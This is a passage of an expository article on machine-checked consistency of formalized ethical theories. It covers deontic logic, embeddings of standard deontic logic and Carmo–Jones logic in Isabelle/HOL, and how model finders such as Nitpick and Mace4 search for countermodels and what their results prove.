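# Machine-checked consistency of formalized ethical theories and computational metaethics

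## What does it mean to check a moral theory by machine?

Machine checking of moral theories is a small field between ethics, logic and computer science. Researchers write an ethical theory as a list of axioms in a formal logic, then run programs that look for contradictions among the axioms and for unintended consequences. Ernst Mally published the first formal system for reasoning about obligation in 1926, before such programs existed, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, became its own branch after Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. The theories and arguments since checked by machine include Kant's categorical imperative, Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme principle of morality, and a paradox about the value of larger and smaller populations.

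Part of the interest comes from people who want to build machines that reason about right and wrong. Such a machine needs moral axioms to start from, and Olson (2026) asks in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* what they are. The obvious candidates are short commands such as "do not harm", but that axiom implies that a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient acts impermissibly. Almost everyone rejects this consequence, even though it involves no contradiction. A program can establish that it follows from the axiom, but it takes a person with moral views to reject it.

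### A theory of three rules

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn on a theory small enough to check by hand. A doctor has a diagnosis, and three rules govern what she does with it:

- She tells the patient or she tells the relatives (t ∨ r).
- If she tells the relatives, she tells the patient too (r → t).
- If she tells the patient, she stays with the patient afterwards (t → s).

These are the theory's axioms, the sentences accepted as true without proof. The letters stand for three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight possible situations. A model is an assignment of meanings to the symbols that makes every axiom true, which here is a situation in which the doctor keeps all three rules. One model is the situation in which she tells the patient, says nothing to the relatives, and stays.

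That one situation is enough to prove the theory consistent. The axioms are true in it, so anything that follows from them must be true in it too. A contradiction can't be true in any situation, so none follows from the axioms.

In the only other model, she also tells the relatives. Each of the remaining six situations breaks a rule. A theorem is a sentence that follows from the axioms, and this theory has a couple that are not axioms themselves. One is that the doctor tells the patient, because she has to tell somebody, and if she tells the relatives she must tell the patient as well. Another, which follows from the first, is that she stays. "She tells the relatives" is not a theorem. The situation in which she tells only the patient is a countermodel, a model of the axioms in which the proposed consequence is false.

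If we add a fourth rule, that the doctor does not stay with any one patient because others are waiting (¬s), the theory becomes inconsistent. No situation satisfies all four rules, but any three of them have a model, so someone who compared the rules two or three at a time would find nothing wrong. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. From "she stays" we can infer "she stays or P" for any sentence P, and from that and "she does not stay" we can infer P. The four-rule theory therefore proves both that the doctor tells the relatives and that she does not.

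Eight situations can be checked without a computer, but theories with quantifiers and dozens of definitions need one. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes the routine for students. The user types a conjecture into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). One attached tool searches for a proof of the conjecture, and another, the model finder Nitpick, searches for a countermodel.

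Consistency in this sense is a weak requirement for a set of moral rules. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed in 1980 that rules are consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defence attorney who must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. The two duties are consistent because there is a possible world in which clients never lie under oath, but this doesn't help an attorney whose client has just lied.

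### Obligation and ideal worlds

The doctor's rules describe what she does when she keeps them. They contain no word for "ought", so the theory cannot describe a doctor who breaks a rule and is wrong to do so; that situation is not a model of the theory. Deontic logic adds an operator, O, for "ought". The formula OA means "it ought to be that A". Permission and prohibition can be defined using O. A is permissible when its negation is not obligatory (PA is short for ¬O¬A), and A is forbidden when its negation is obligatory (FA is short for O¬A).

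Logicians explain O using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to any world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the first world happens in them. OA is true at a world when A is true in all the worlds that are ideal relative to it. A is permissible when it is true in at least one of those worlds and forbidden when it is true in none. A model now has more parts than it did in the doctor example. It consists of a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are ideal relative to which, and a record of what is true at each world.

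The benchmark system built on this idea is standard deontic logic, or SDL. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, SDL contains all of ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that from A and A → B one may infer B, and adds three principles:

- K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
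- D: OA → ¬O¬A. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem, so is OA.

D corresponds to the assumption that every world has at least one ideal world. Suppose OA is true at some world. Then A is true in all of that world's ideal worlds. If O¬A were also true at the same world, A would be both true and false in at least one ideal world, which is impossible.

SDL omits the principle OA → A because people sometimes break their obligations. A countermodel with two worlds represents this formally. The doctor walks out in the first world and stays in the second, which is the only ideal world relative to both. In the first world, she ought to stay but does not.

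With O available, the doctor's rules become O(t ∨ r), O(r → t) and O(t → s), from which SDL proves Os. The fourth rule becomes O¬s. Os and O¬s contradict each other only given D, because the contradictory of Os is ¬Os, and deriving ¬Os from O¬s requires D. Without D, there can be a world from whose standpoint no world is ideal. Both formulas are true at that world, because any claim about "every ideal world" holds when there are none.

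A verdict of inconsistency always concerns a theory together with a logic, and people dispute the logical principle D, which says that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. If she ought to save each child but cannot save both, and if whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings with it is also obligatory, then she ought not to save her son, because saving her daughter means not saving him. But she also ought to save him, which contradicts D. Some philosophers conclude that there are no genuine dilemmas and that Sophie's only obligation was to save one child or the other. Those who believe in dilemmas commonly give up the principle about what obligatory acts bring with them. A program can work out which combinations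 of these claims have a model, but not which combination to believe.

### Four ways to fail

People look for inconsistency first, and real theories do have it. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds Kant's Formula of Universal Law to a logic of conditional obligation in Isabelle/HOL. Under the formula, people should act only on a principle, or maxim, that they can at the same time will as a universal law. Singh found that the axiom leads to a contradiction if it also covers badly formed maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". When such maxims were excluded, Nitpick found a model.

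A theory can also be consistent while its moral terms add no information. According to Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026), in *Mally's Deontic Logic*, Mally's 1926 system implies that A is obligatory if and only if A is the case, a consequence that Karl Menger objected to in 1939 and that almost all later deontic logicians have found unacceptable. A search for contradictions would not expose this fault. In a model with a single world that is ideal from its own standpoint, every axiom of SDL holds, yet a statement is obligatory exactly when it is true. The search would also miss a theory that puts all acts in one class, for instance by permitting everything that anyone could do. The only obligations SDL guarantees are logical truths, such as "the doctor stays or she does not". To find a collapse, one has to use a prover to look for a proof that A and OA are equivalent, or a model finder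 to look for a model in which one avoidable act is obligatory and another is not.

A principle can also hold vacuously, because its conditions are never met. Suppose the doctor has a further rule that if she tells the relatives and not the patient, she must apologize. The original rules already exclude that case, so the new rule is true in every model, and so is the opposite rule, that she must not apologize in that case. A proof assistant will accept both as theorems. Searching for a model in which the condition holds reveals the problem, since there is none.

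Singh's definitions, read literally, seem to contain a case of this. To will a maxim is to perform its act in every world where its circumstances hold. A maxim is well-formed for an agent only if, in every world, the circumstances hold and the agent does *not* perform the act. So no agent can will a maxim that is well-formed for her, and the part of the test that begins by supposing that everyone wills it has nothing to apply to. This is easy to miss because each definition looks reasonable by itself.

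The last fault is weakness, where an axiom adds nothing to the underlying logic. "It ought to be that the doctor stays or does not stay" looks like a moral rule but is already a theorem of SDL. Singh guarded against this by using Nitpick to search for a countermodel to Kant's formula in the base logic alone. Nitpick found one, so the formula does not follow from that logic, and adding it as an axiom changes what can be proved. An absurd axiom can also pass this test, and Singh ran further tests for properties that Kantians expect, such as that obligations never contradict one another.

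Weakness and inconsistency are opposite extremes in how many situations a set of rules leaves possible, as the doctor's rules show. With no rules, all eight situations were possible. Three rules left two, and adding the fourth left none, which made the set inconsistent. An axiom that is too weak leaves all eight. Counting the remaining models does not detect collapse or vacuity, because both concern what those models are like, so a researcher who checks only whether a model exists will miss them.

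### Computational metaethics

Gert-Jan Lokhorst named this kind of work computational metaethics in 2011. He saw it as a step beyond deontic logic, which puts informal reasoning about what people ought to do into symbols so that programs can carry it out. In computational metaethics, a program reasons about the systems of moral reasoning themselves. Lokhorst's motive was partly practical. A robot needs a list of dos and don'ts to act well, but the list may be inconsistent or incomplete, and its designers, or the robot itself, should be able to find out. In his demonstration, a program accepted or rejected logics based on which formulas could be proved when they were combined with Mally's principles.

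*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the neighbouring field of machine ethics as bringing moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. A machine ethics program would work out whether the doctor should stay with her patient, whereas a program for computational metaethics, in Lokhorst's sense, would test whether the rules about staying have a model.

Lokhorst also uses "metaethics" differently than most philosophers would expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* defines the subject as the attempt to understand the presuppositions and commitments of moral thought, talk and practice. Its questions include whether there are moral facts, how anyone could learn about them, and whether morality is more a matter of taste than of truth. Lokhorst's "meta" is closer to the one in "metamathematics", which studies formal systems and what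 they prove. The doctor's three rules have two models whether moral rules state facts or merely express attitudes, so searching for models can't settle which they do.

The two subjects meet at one question, which is whether an "ought" can follow from premises that contain no "ought". This is an old question in metaethics proper, and it is also a question about which formulas a logic proves. Lokhorst listed freedom from such inferences among the criteria that a program might apply in future, though he doubted that the computer could establish it.

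## How is a moral theory written so that a proof assistant can read it?

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic (HOL), which goes back to Alonzo Church's type theory. HOL has the connectives of ordinary logic, functions, and quantifiers that range over properties and functions as well as individuals. It has no built-in symbol for "ought", so anyone formalizing "the doctor ought to stay" must first define "ought" in those terms. The usual method is a shallow embedding, which defines each operator of the moral logic directly as an expression of HOL.

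### Propositions as functions

Every expression in HOL has a type. The two truth values have the type bool, and a user can declare another type, i, for possible worlds. "The doctor stays" is true in some worlds and false in others, so HOL can represent it as a function s of type i ⇒ bool, which takes a world and returns a truth value. In the two-world model where the doctor walks out at w₁ and stays at w₂, s(w₁) is false and s(w₂) is true.

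The connectives then become operations on these functions. HOL writes "λw. …" for the function that takes a world w and returns whatever stands after the dot. Four definitions cover most of what SDL needs:

- ¬A := λw. ¬A(w)
- A ∧ B := λw. A(w) ∧ B(w)
- OA := λw. ∀v. R(w, v) → A(v)
- ⌊A⌋ := ∀w. A(w)

The "¬" on the left is new and applies to propositions, while the one on the right is HOL's own and applies to truth values. R(w, v) means that v is ideal relative to w, so the third line is the familiar rule that OA holds when A is true in all the ideal worlds. The last line defines validity as truth at every world. ⌊A⌋ does not depend on a world, so it is an ordinary HOL sentence that a prover can try to prove.

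Suppose w₂ is the only world that is ideal relative to w₁. Then (Os)(w₁) unfolds to "for every v, if R(w₁, v), then s(v)", which is equivalent to s(w₂) and therefore true. Since s(w₁) is false, this is the earlier countermodel to OA → A, written in HOL.

Given these definitions, two of SDL's principles, K and necessitation, can be proved rather than assumed. At any world, K becomes the claim that if B holds in every ideal world where A holds, and A holds in every ideal world, then B holds in every ideal world. This follows from the ordinary meaning of "every". Necessitation follows because whatever is true at all worlds is true at the ideal ones. Only D requires a further assumption, that every world has at least one ideal world, ∀w. ∃v. R(w, v). Logicians call such a relation serial.

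The same method extends to richer theories. "Every agent has a right to freedom" needs a quantifier over individuals, and "for all x, φ(x)" becomes λw. ∀x. φ(x)(w). *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) formalizes Gewirth's argument, which needs sentences containing "I" because it starts from what an agent must accept about herself. The paper gives each proposition a second input, a context that fixes who is speaking. "I act for a purpose" is then a function that takes a context and a world and returns a truth value.

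### A clause for conditional obligation

Carmo–Jones logic was made for duties that arise when someone has broken another duty, and it does not work with one set of ideal worlds. It has a function, ob, that takes two sets of worlds. The first is a context and the second is a proposition, which HOL can treat as the set of worlds where it is true. The function returns "true" when the proposition is obligatory in that context. In the Isabelle code of Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, the clause for conditional obligation amounts to:

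O(A|B) := λw. ob(B)(A)

If the doctor ought to apologize given that she has walked out, then ob returns "true" when given the set of worlds where she walks out and then the set where she apologizes. The variable w does not occur after the dot, so a conditional obligation has the same truth value at every world.

Obligations that vary from world to world need another function, av. It assigns to each world its "actual versions", roughly the alternatives still open there. The logic's "actual" obligation has two parts:

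OₐA := λw. ob(av(w))(A) ∧ (∃v. av(w)(v) ∧ ¬A(v))

For A to be an actual obligation, it must be obligatory in the context of the open alternatives, and it must be false in at least one of them. The second condition means that nobody has an actual obligation to do something unavoidable. "The doctor stays or does not stay" is therefore never an actual obligation, although standard deontic logic (SDL) makes it obligatory.

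In SDL, if the doctor ought to stay, then she ought to stay or sing, because she stays or sings in every world where she stays. The definition of O(A|B) doesn't guarantee this inference, since ob could return "true" for the narrower set of worlds and "false" for the wider one. Any regularity among obligations has to come from conditions the logician places on ob, such as the condition that an impossible proposition is never obligatory.

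### Definitions and axioms

Each line with ":=" defines a new symbol as shorthand for an expression that HOL already has. Replacing every O in a proof with the longer expression gives a proof without O. So if the definitions led to a contradiction, HOL would have contained one already. This argument works only if the new symbol does not appear in its own definition. Isabelle rejects "P := ¬P", which would be a contradiction.

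The symbols R, av and ob do not abbreviate longer expressions. The user declares them without fixing what they mean, then restricts their meaning with axioms. An axiom can introduce a contradiction because its symbols cannot be replaced by definitions. For example, adding both ⌊Os⌋ and ⌊O¬s⌋ as axioms to the embedding of SDL produces a contradiction, given seriality.

This contradiction is in HOL itself, so Isabelle can now prove falsehoods outside the ethics too, even 0 = 1. This is why people who formalize moral theories run consistency checks. In the 2018 file, Benzmüller and colleagues define the operators and place eight axioms on av, ob and a third function, pv, which gives a world's "potential versions". Nitpick then finds a model of the axioms.

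A moral theory usually contains both definitions and axioms. The formalization of Gewirth's theory defines "a person has a right to something" to mean that nobody ought to interfere with that person's having it. It assumes as an axiom that freedom and well-being are necessary for acting on any purpose.

Replacing axioms with definitions makes inconsistency less likely, but it doesn't make the theory more plausible. For example, the definition OA := A is consistent, but it makes everything that happens obligatory. Singh's definitions of willing and of a well-formed maxim were also consistent, though they cause vacuity.

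A cautious author could instead write the moral principles as premises of each theorem ("if these principles hold, then…"). Contradictory principles would then not make HOL inconsistent, but the theorem would be vacuous. To rule that out, the author would still have to find a model of the premises.

### Showing that the embedding is the right logic

An embedding can be consistent and still encode a different logic from the one its author intended. If a typo turned R(w, v) into R(v, w) in the definition of O, seriality would no longer guarantee D, and the system would not be SDL. Logicians therefore try to prove that an embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. A faithful embedding "neither loses nor invents theorems", as *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* (2026) puts it.

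The proof for Carmo–Jones logic goes through models in both directions:

1. Start with any Carmo–Jones model and turn it into a model of HOL. Its worlds become the objects of type i, and av, pv and ob keep their meanings. Check that the eight axioms come out true.
2. Show that a formula is true at a world exactly when its translation returns "true" for that world. This is a proof by induction, which begins with the simplest formulas and covers each way of building longer ones.
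3. Go the other way, and turn any HOL model of the eight axioms into a Carmo–Jones model.

If a formula fails in some Carmo–Jones model, its translation fails in the matching HOL model, so only valid formulas have valid translations. Conversely, if a translation fails in some HOL model of the axioms, the original formula fails in a Carmo–Jones model, so every valid formula has a valid translation. The HOL models are Henkin models, in which the type i ⇒ bool need not include every function from i to bool. HOL has complete proof systems for validity in these models, so every valid translation has a proof, though a program may not find it.

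Benzmüller and colleagues wrote this proof on paper, and in the 2018 preprint the induction step for conditional obligation swaps the duty and the condition. Exchanging two letters fixes it, and the Isabelle code has the right order, but a proof assistant would have rejected the step. Even a correct paper proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the code, so embeddings also need testing.

### Deep embeddings

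To prove by machine that a translation into HOL is faithful, the user must also define the original logic in HOL, separately from the translation. A deep embedding does this by treating formulas as data. The user declares a type whose members are atoms, negations, conditionals and so on, and writes a separate function that determines whether a formula is true at a given world in a given model.

In a deep embedding, "she stays" and "it is not the case that she doesn't stay" are two different formulas, while in a shallow embedding they are the same function, because they return the same truth value at every world. A deep embedding can therefore support theorems about formulas themselves, such as all formulas of a certain length. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) acknowledges that a shallow embedding gives up tools that depend on syntax. With a shallow embedding, however, provers can work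 directly on the unfolded HOL formulas, without going through an evaluation function.

In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, Benzmüller (2025) compares one deep and two shallow embeddings of propositional modal logic, the family to which SDL belongs. In the heavier shallow version, each formula takes the set of worlds, the relation R and the facts at each world as arguments. In the lighter version, it takes only a world. He proved in Isabelle that the versions agree, by induction with automatic tactics for the steps. This holds for every R, including the serial ones, so it also covers propositional SDL.

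Benzmüller also compared how well the tools performed on each version, using 38 true statements and 5 false ones. The provers found proofs for 36 of the true statements in the lighter shallow version, 34 in the heavier shallow version and 33 in the deep one. Nitpick refuted all five false statements in the lighter shallow version and the deep one, and four in the heavier shallow version. Benzmüller calls the results inconclusive, and the gaps are small. Still, I would expect the lighter version to do better because its formulas are much shorter once unfolded.

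Machine-checked proofs of faithfulness have since been extended to more expressive logics. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) covers a logic with quantifiers over individuals, and *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* covers one that also quantifies over sets. The formalized ethical theories mostly depend on logics of conditional obligation, whose established faithfulness proofs are still on paper. Benzmüller suggests that the new technique could replace these paper proofs.

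### LogiKEy

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) turned this practice into a general framework called LogiKEy ("Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology"), which has three layers on top of HOL. The lowest contains embedded logics, such as SDL or System E, whose whole embedding takes about 30 lines. The middle contains moral and legal theories, and the top contains applications. One proposed application is a component that checks an AI planner's suggested actions against a formalized theory before the system carries them out.

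The framework's advice for the middle layer is to decide first how much detail the theory needs, then list its basic notions, quantifiers and modal words ("ought", "may", "necessarily"), and only then choose a logic that can express them. The author tests for consistency while writing, and if the theory has unexpected consequences, she may revise it or go back and change the logic.

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (Benzmüller and Parent, 2018) uses the same notation for OA in SDL and Carmo–Jones logic, so that the logics are easy to exchange. In Carmo–Jones logic, OA abbreviates O(A|⊤), where ⊤ is true at every world. Benzmüller and Parent wrote a few data-protection norms in a file that imports one of the two embeddings. The norms were inconsistent in SDL, but changing only the import to Carmo–Jones logic let Nitpick find a model.

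The wording of the norms stayed fixed in this experiment, but the same line unfolds into different HOL formulas under the two imports, so in one sense the experiment compared two theories with a common text. Whether they count as the same set of norms depends on which reading of "ought" the drafters intended, which a person has to judge. A later comparison by Benzmüller and colleagues is harder to interpret because they moved similar norms from SDL to System E and also rewrote them as conditional obligations.

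One objection to LogiKEy is that its variety is superficial, since every logic is encoded in classical HOL. In their 2026 guide to teaching with the framework, Benzmüller and colleagues reply that they chose HOL for its expressiveness and good tools, and that they don't regard it as the one true logic. This reply seems right about the moral logics, which can reject classical principles even though HOL accepts them. But the reasoning about those logics is still classical, and someone who rejects classical logic altogether would have to redo it in a different host logic.

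By late 2026 Benzmüller had ported one set of the framework's embeddings and proofs, for a modal argument for the existence of God, from Isabelle to the proof assistant Lean 4. A companion tool draws Nitpick's models as diagrams. Recent applications include formalizations of mental privacy and of a "right to know". *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) applies LogiKEy to checking the reasoning of language models. The logic is interchangeable, and SDL is one of the options.

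According to the teaching guide, language models now produce serviceable first drafts of a formalization from a description in ordinary language. Isabelle's tools can then show whether a draft proves the intended conclusion or allows an unintended countermodel. The student still has to judge whether the definitions and assumptions match what the original description meant.

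## How does a model finder search for a countermodel, and what does its answer prove?

Once an embedding has translated a moral theory into HOL formulas, provers and model finders can both be applied to it, and Isabelle's "try" command runs both. The model finder's result is often more useful. Blanchette and Nipkow (2010), in *Nitpick*, report anecdotal evidence that most "theorems" are false when people first type them into a proof assistant, typically because of a typo or a missing assumption.

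### From a moral theory to a propositional puzzle

Nitpick looks for finite models and fixes their size before it starts. It assigns a size to each of the theory's basic types, such as worlds and persons. One such assignment, say two worlds and one person, is called a scope, and it determines the sizes of all other types. For example, a proposition is a function from worlds to truth values, so a model with two worlds and two truth values has four propositions.

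Within a scope, every quantifier ranges over a known list. With two worlds, "A holds at every world" becomes "A holds at w₁ and A holds at w₂", and "A holds at some world" becomes "A holds at w₁ or A holds at w₂". Each fact the theory leaves open, such as whether w₂ is ideal relative to w₁, becomes a letter that is either true or false. The result is a formula of propositional logic, like the doctor's three rules but longer.

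Nitpick leaves part of this translation to another program, Kodkod, which passes the finished formula to a SAT solver. The solver looks for an assignment of "true" and "false" to the letters that makes the whole formula true. The formula combines the axioms with the negation of the conjecture, so any solution describes a countermodel.

If a scope has no solution, Nitpick tries another. According to the 2012 edition of the user's guide, Blanchette's *Picking Nits*, Nitpick by default tries sizes from 1 to 10 for each type and stops after 30 seconds. A theory with four basic types has 10,000 combinations of sizes in that range. Nitpick can skip most of them if it can show that any countermodel of one size guarantees countermodels of all larger sizes. Not every conjecture has this property. For example, "There are exactly three worlds" is false in a model with two worlds but true in a model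 with three.

### The search done by hand

The first section's two-world countermodel to OA → A, in which the doctor walks out, is small enough to find by hand. A model finder working in standard deontic logic (SDL) could find it as follows.

The model finder starts with one world, w₁. Seriality requires w₁ to have at least one ideal world, and w₁ itself is the only candidate. OA then holds at w₁ exactly when A does, so there is no countermodel of this size.

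With two worlds, there are six letters. Four describe the relation: r₁₂, for instance, means that w₂ is ideal relative to w₁. The other two, a₁ and a₂, mean that A is true at w₁ and at w₂. If we give the name w₁ to the world where the principle fails, the requirements are:

- Each world has an ideal world: (r₁₁ ∨ r₁₂) ∧ (r₂₁ ∨ r₂₂).
- OA is true at w₁: (r₁₁ → a₁) ∧ (r₁₂ → a₂).
- A is false at w₁: ¬a₁.

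The last line makes a₁ false. Then r₁₁ must be false too, because r₁₁ → a₁. Since w₁ must have at least one ideal world, r₁₂ is true, and therefore a₂ is true. Each of these steps was forced, and SAT solvers take all forced steps before they guess a value. Only r₂₁ and r₂₂ remain, and any choice works except making both false.

That gives three countermodels. The doctor's is the one where r₂₂ is true and r₂₁ is false. If the principle fails at w₂ instead, there are three more, which are the first three with the worlds renamed. So 6 of the 64 ways of filling in the letters are countermodels. Kodkod adds constraints that keep the solver from checking many such copies.

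### How quickly the search grows

With n worlds, the relation needs n² letters and each atomic sentence needs n. A theory with one atomic sentence therefore has 2^(n²) possible relations and 2^n possible valuations (ways of making the sentence true or false at the worlds).

| Worlds | Relations | Valuations | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 | 8 | 4,096 |
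| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 32 | 1,073,741,824 |

Trying the candidates one at a time would soon become impractical. A SAT solver does better because each forced step rules out a large share of them at once. For instance, making a₁ false rules out half. Blanchette and Nipkow give the example of fitting 30 pigeons into 29 holes with at most one pigeon in each. There are 870 pairs of a pigeon and a hole, and so 2^870 candidates, but Kodkod can show in under a second that none of them works. By comparison, ten worlds and one atomic sentence need only 110 letters.

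Carmo–Jones logic requires more computation. Its function ob takes two sets of worlds as arguments, and n worlds have 2^n sets, so ob alone needs 4^n letters. That is 16 letters for two worlds, 64 for three, and more than a million for ten. A search is likely to run out of time long before it reaches ten worlds.

Many wrong conjectures fail in very small models. In their work on Gewirth, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller distinguish a sentence that is true whenever someone utters it from a sentence that is true at every world. Nitpick showed that the first property does not imply the second by finding a countermodel with one context and two worlds. The sentence is true at the speaker's own world and false at the other.

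### Mace4 and MaGIC

William McCune's Mace4 works in first-order logic, which can quantify over individuals but not over properties. McCune explains in *Mace4 Reference Manual and Guide* that, for each domain size, the program constructs every instance of the formulas over the domain and then applies a decision procedure based on rewriting equations. Its models contain only one kind of object, so a user who wanted both worlds and persons would have to put them in the same domain and add predicates to tell them apart.

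The Prover9 Manual's *Mace4 (Models And CounterExamples)* (2009) uses an example from algebra. A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition, and the question is whether the order of the two inputs ever matters. Mace4 starts at size 2 by default and works upwards. The smallest group in which the order matters has six elements, so Mace4 finds no counterexample at sizes 2 to 5. Someone who stopped the search there might well conclude, wrongly, that the order never matters.

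MaGIC, a program by John Slaney, searches for countermodels that are tables of truth values and don't need to contain worlds. Each table has a handful of values, some of which count as acceptable, and specifies what each connective does to them. In a countermodel, the axioms of the logic always receive an acceptable value, while the conjecture sometimes receives an unacceptable one. This method suits logics whose "if… then" differs from the classical one. Lokhorst (2011), in *Computational Meta-Ethics*, found MaGIC especially suitable for relevant logics, in which "if A then B" requires some connection between A and B. He also used Mace4, a first-order program. His input files treat formulas as objects and have a predicate for "provable", which lets Mace4 search for the same sort of table.

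Lokhorst ran the model finders at the same time as the prover Prover9. If a formula follows from the axioms, it has no countermodel, so a prover and a model finder that both work correctly can't both succeed, although they can both fail. Two of his logics are undecidable, so no program can give the right verdict on every formula. A search in such a logic may go on forever. This did not happen with the formulas he tested, but Lokhorst remarks that it would be fatal for a robot on a battlefield or in a hospital.

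### Sledgehammer

Sledgehammer searches for proofs for Isabelle users, roughly as Prover9 did for Lokhorst. It selects seemingly relevant facts from the theory and its libraries and sends them, with the conjecture, to several external programs. Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow describe two types of these programs in *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL*. Resolution provers assume the negation of the conjecture and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. SMT solvers extend SAT solving with methods for equations, numbers and the like.

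When an external prover succeeds, Sledgehammer uses the result mainly to identify which facts the proof needs. It then suggests a short command that Isabelle can use to construct its own proof, checking every step. A bug in an external prover may waste the user's time, but it cannot add a false theorem to the theory.

A prover can also fail on a valid argument. Benzmüller and colleagues teach an example that George Boolos devised, in which a conclusion follows from five axioms. It has a first-order proof in the calculi that automatic provers use, but even the shortest one has more steps than anyone could physically write down. Once a person supplies a single higher-order definition, the provers find a proof within milliseconds.

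### What a model proves

To check a theory for consistency, the user enters "False" as a conjecture and runs Nitpick. "False" fails in every model, so any countermodel to it is a model of the axioms. If such a model exists, no contradiction follows from the axioms.

This conclusion depends on the tool having worked correctly. Blanchette and Nipkow sketch a proof that their basic translation is sound, meaning that a solution to the propositional puzzle always corresponds to a real countermodel. But Isabelle does not recheck Nitpick's models the way it rechecks Sledgehammer's proofs. Users can turn on an option that passes a model to one of Isabelle's automatic proof methods for confirmation, but Blanchette warns that the result is usually inconclusive.

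Nitpick's early record is reassuring. When the computer scientist Geoff Sutcliffe ran it on a standard collection of problems, it produced countermodels to five formulas that the provers TPS and LEO-II had supposedly proved. The conflict exposed two bugs in TPS and one in LEO-II. Readers can also check small countermodels by hand, and the two-world countermodel to OA → A takes about a minute.

Nitpick labels each countermodel "genuine", "quasi genuine" or "potentially spurious". A quasi genuine countermodel is genuine unless the user chose a risky option or the countermodel violates an axiom that Nitpick left out.

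By default, Nitpick selects which of the user's axioms to consider based on the symbols in the conjecture. A consistency check tests the conjecture "False", which contains none of the theory's symbols, so Nitpick might leave out moral principles entered as axioms and report a model that violates them. Someone running this check should therefore turn on the setting that includes all user axioms. Even then, Nitpick can skip some axioms that apply to many types at once, in which case it labels the result "quasi genuine".

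Isabelle comes with a file of examples, *Theory Manual_Nits*, that records the expected label next to each search. If a later run gives a different label, Nitpick raises an error. Anyone formalizing a moral theory could do the same to notice when a revised definition rules out a model.

### What a failed search proves

If Nitpick finds no model of the axioms, this is only what Blanchette calls "an indication that the axioms might be unsatisfiable". The smallest model may be larger than the sizes Nitpick tried, as with the six-element group, or the search may have run out of time. Some consistent theories have no finite models, and for these, trying larger sizes or allowing more time will not help.

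Consider three axioms about which worlds are better than which:

- If u is better than v and v is better than w, then u is better than w.
- No world is better than itself.
- For every world, there is a better one.

Someone might accept all three axioms because they think any world could be improved by making one more person happy. If there are only two worlds, w₁ and w₂, then by the second axiom neither is better than itself, so by the third each must be better than the other. By the first axiom, w₁ is then better than itself, which contradicts the second.

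The same thing happens with any finite number of worlds. If you start at one world and keep moving to a better one, you eventually return to a world you have already visited, and by the first axiom that world is better than itself. But the axioms are consistent, because they all hold when the worlds are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "better" means "greater".

Nitpick will not find this model however many worlds it tries, and Sledgehammer will not find a contradiction because there is none. The user sees two failed searches, and might see the same with an inconsistent theory whose contradiction is hard to derive.

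Declaring that the worlds are natural numbers doesn't solve the problem, because Nitpick represents them by a finite part, such as 0 to 9, and treats everything beyond it as unknown. An axiom about all numbers can then come out false or unknown, but not true, since some of its instances lie outside that part. At best, Nitpick can find a model that may be spurious. It can even miss obvious countermodels. Blanchette's example is the false conjecture that every property holds of the successor function, which takes each number to the next. In the range from 0 to 9, the number 9 has no successor, so the function is only partly defined and Nitpick reports no counterexample.

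A person can solve this problem by thinking of the model herself. She defines "better" as "greater" on the natural numbers and uses Isabelle to prove that the three axioms hold, which is easy. This is also better evidence than a model from Nitpick, because Isabelle checks the proof.

In propositional SDL, a failed search can prove that a formula has no countermodel. If a formula of that logic has a countermodel, it has one with at most 2^k worlds, where k is the number of its subformulas, including the formula itself. OA → A has three (A, OA and the whole conditional), so a complete search up to eight worlds would determine whether it has a countermodel. For a formula with ten subformulas, the bound is 1,024 worlds. Theories that quantify over persons, acts or properties generally have no such bound.

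To prove a theory inconsistent, the user must derive "False" from its axioms, and so gives "False" as a goal to Sledgehammer instead of Nitpick. If Isabelle accepts the resulting proof, the axioms contradict one another, and no search for models is needed to show it.

### Models that are too easy to find

Nitpick normally tries the smallest sizes first and stops at the first model it finds. If a theory has a one-world model, the user is likely to see that one, and such a model is only weak evidence that the theory is any good.

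A one-world model of standard deontic logic (SDL) makes everything that happens obligatory. In Carmo–Jones logic, a one-world model contains no actual obligations. A proposition can be actually obligatory only if it is false in at least one open alternative, but anything false in the only world is impossible, and an impossible proposition is never obligatory in this logic. A theory that states many duties can therefore pass its consistency check in a model where nobody has an actual obligation.

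A larger model can be just as uninformative if nothing happens in it that the theory is about. Suppose the doctor has these rules, in SDL:

- If she walks out, she ought to apologize to the patient.
- If she walks out, she ought to keep away from the patient.
- It ought to be that if she apologizes, she does not keep away.

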